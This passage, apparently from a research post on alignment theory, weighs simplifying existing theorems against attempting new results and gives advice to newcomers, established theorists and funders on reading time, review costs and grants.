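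Demski's experience and the reports from Pixton and Karagila suggest that late 2026 is closer to the fourth row than the last. But the third row's assumption may be too pessimistic for alignment theory, because so few people work on it that perhaps nobody else would have asked the question. In that case the new result in the fourth row would be worth 600 hours, still a little less than 730.

The comparison leaves out rare, very large successes. If an attempt at a new result had a one in a thousand chance of being worth a million hours, that chance would add 1,000 hours to its expected value, more than most of the other numbers in the comparison. A simplification might have such a chance too, as slice rank suggests for mathematics. Someone who believes that one breakthrough could decide whether alignment succeeds should focus mainly on which project is more likely to lead to it, and much less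 on reading time.

### Questions to ask of a particular theorem

1. *Who would read a better version this year?* If the author can't name five people, the saving in reading time is probably small. Those five can also say where they got stuck.
2. *Do people rely on the theorem or only on its title?* If they cite it for a claim that the proof does not support, a restatement can correct them even if it makes nothing else easier.
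3. *Which assumptions does the proof actually use?* Dropping them one at a time is a cheap test, and it is how the power-seeking theorems came to cover agents that are not optimal.
4. *Does the main step make sense without the theorem?* If so, it probably deserves its own name and a general statement, since people reuse lemmas and definitions more easily than whole proofs.
5. *Would the later result follow from the old proof with an afternoon's work?* Then it is better to write down the later result.
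6. *How good is an AI model's explanation today?* This takes an hour to test. The judge should be someone who doesn't yet understand the theorem, because an explanation can seem clear to a person who does.

### A newcomer, an established theorist and a funder

Newcomers usually have a lower chance of proving something new. If that chance were 5% instead of 25%, the new result in the first table would be worth 70 hours. Newcomers are also likely to write weaker simplifications, but they learn from writing them, which is worthwhile even if nobody else reads the result. After the experience of 2022, a sensible rule is to show a draft to one person who needs the theorem and publish it if it helps that person or contains something new, such as a counterexample or a missing assumption. Wentworth adds that asking researchers whether they would like help is an underused way to find an adjunct role.

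Established theorists should probably start with their own unfinished explanations, because they know motives and failed attempts that nobody else can reconstruct. Bessis announced what he considers his best theorem in a remark on the last slide of a talk, and soon became too busy with a startup to write it up. He hoped a younger mathematician would do so, but now thinks that claiming the result removed the incentive. The same could easily happen with AI-generated theorems that someone posts and nobody understands. Theorists who use AI provers can avoid adding to this problem by rewriting the results in their own words before publishing them as findings, as Demski is attempting to do. He released his raw notes earlier, with a warning, so others could join in.

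Funders can support both kinds of work, and careful reading costs little compared with producing a paper. The Alignment Journal expects to pay reviewers about $3,000 per paper in total and estimates that a typical research paper in the United States costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, so reviewing adds 1.5% to 6% to the cost. Distill's experience suggests paying skilled editors and distillers for their time instead of relying on prizes or a journal's prestige.

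Existing grant programmes may not fund simplifications by default. The British government's AI Security Institute received over 800 applications in the first round of its Alignment Project and funded 60. It judged them partly on innovation, which probably puts pure simplifications at a disadvantage. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* mentions a small budget for outside research and shared infrastructure, which might suit this kind of work better. A funder could also follow up after two years on every simplification it supports, including those nobody used, to get a first real estimate to replace the invented 5%.
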